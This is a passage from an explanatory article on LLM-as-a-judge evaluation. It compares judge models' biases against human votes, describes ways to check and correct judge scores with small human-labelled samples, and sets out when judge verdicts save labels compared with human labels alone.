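Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on each of their 22 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. But both judges scored Google's and OpenAI's chatbots higher than the voters did and Anthropic's lower. The voters had already put Google's and OpenAI's chatbots in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three, so these biases mostly widened existing gaps. Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's chatbots, against the voters' ranking. On another set of chatbots, Opus and Sonnet could well do better than Haiku and Flash-Lite.

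A second judge was a poor substitute for human labels. Where Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed, they were right on 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the other. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors, but it left a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs, and one of those was wrong. A team couldn't tell from the verdicts alone which situation it was in.

Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. Users vote for the answer they like, which isn't always the better one. Han and Kim had registered six judges but dropped one after seeing some results, for what they describe as a logistical reason. They also planned a comparison with prediction-powered inference but didn't run it, so the study doesn't show how many votes it would have taken to correct the three weaker judges' totals.

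### Checking that a correction carries over to a new system

Labelling a sample for every new version of an agent is expensive, so teams want to reuse an old correction. Landesberg and Narayan's method first uses labelled outputs from one system to fit a function that turns a judge's score into a predicted label. For each new system, people then label 50 to 200 outputs, and the team averages the difference between actual and predicted labels. If the average is close to zero, the old correction still gives the right total. Otherwise the team fits a new one or reports no overall figure for that system.

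Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. A correction learned on the first version passed the check on a rerun of that version, on a version with a different prompt and on a larger model. It failed on a version told to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still correctly ranked that version last. In a separate test on short programs, GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, and the predictions were 0.065 too high. The labels in the chatbot test came from GPT-5, so the test doesn't show that the corrected scores match people's.

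Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. When bad changes are rare, 50 labels would reveal only a very large shift. An average error near zero can also hide errors that cancel, such as predictions that are too high for long changes and too low for short ones. When such errors matter, Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing predicted and actual labels within each tenth of the predicted range.

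In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each LLM then judged all the feedback. On average, the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This makes $d-f$ only about 0.2, so the error-rate formula would multiply by about five any error in the measured share of feedback rejected. The paper instead fits a regression to the judges' verdicts on human-labelled feedback from several LLMs, and uses it to estimate how much of a new LLM's feedback is valid.

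| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single judge, worst case | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled systems | 1.2 |

According to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, labelling feedback from the five systems took about 200 person-hours. People had labelled only six systems, so fitting the correction on five leaves one for testing. The effort may be worthwhile for a team that will grade dozens of new models on the same programs, as long as the judges grade the new models' feedback the way they graded the old. For a single comparison, labelling a sample of the new model's feedback is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

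### When to use the human labels alone

Arawjo's limits of 0.4 and 0.2 for the squared correlation reflect how many labels a judge saves. At 0.4, the simulations gave an average gain equal to 57% more labels. At 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%, which hardly justifies the extra work and assumptions. The code judge's squared correlation is right at the 0.2 limit.

The error-rate formula needs a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when it beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels on randomly chosen items and unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad items, it has to be right on at least 85% of each, even in the best case, where half the items are bad. A judge that is right on 90% of each helps only when between 17% and 83% of items are bad. When 5% are bad, it has to be right on about 96% of each. None of the seven judges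 they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Teams using such a judge therefore still need to budget for at least half the labels they would need without it.

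A team should also leave out the judge's verdicts when it can label every item, since the effective sample size then equals the number of labels. If its only labels come from rejected changes or a curated set, it should label a random sample instead, even a small one, and report an interval wide enough to reflect the sample's size.
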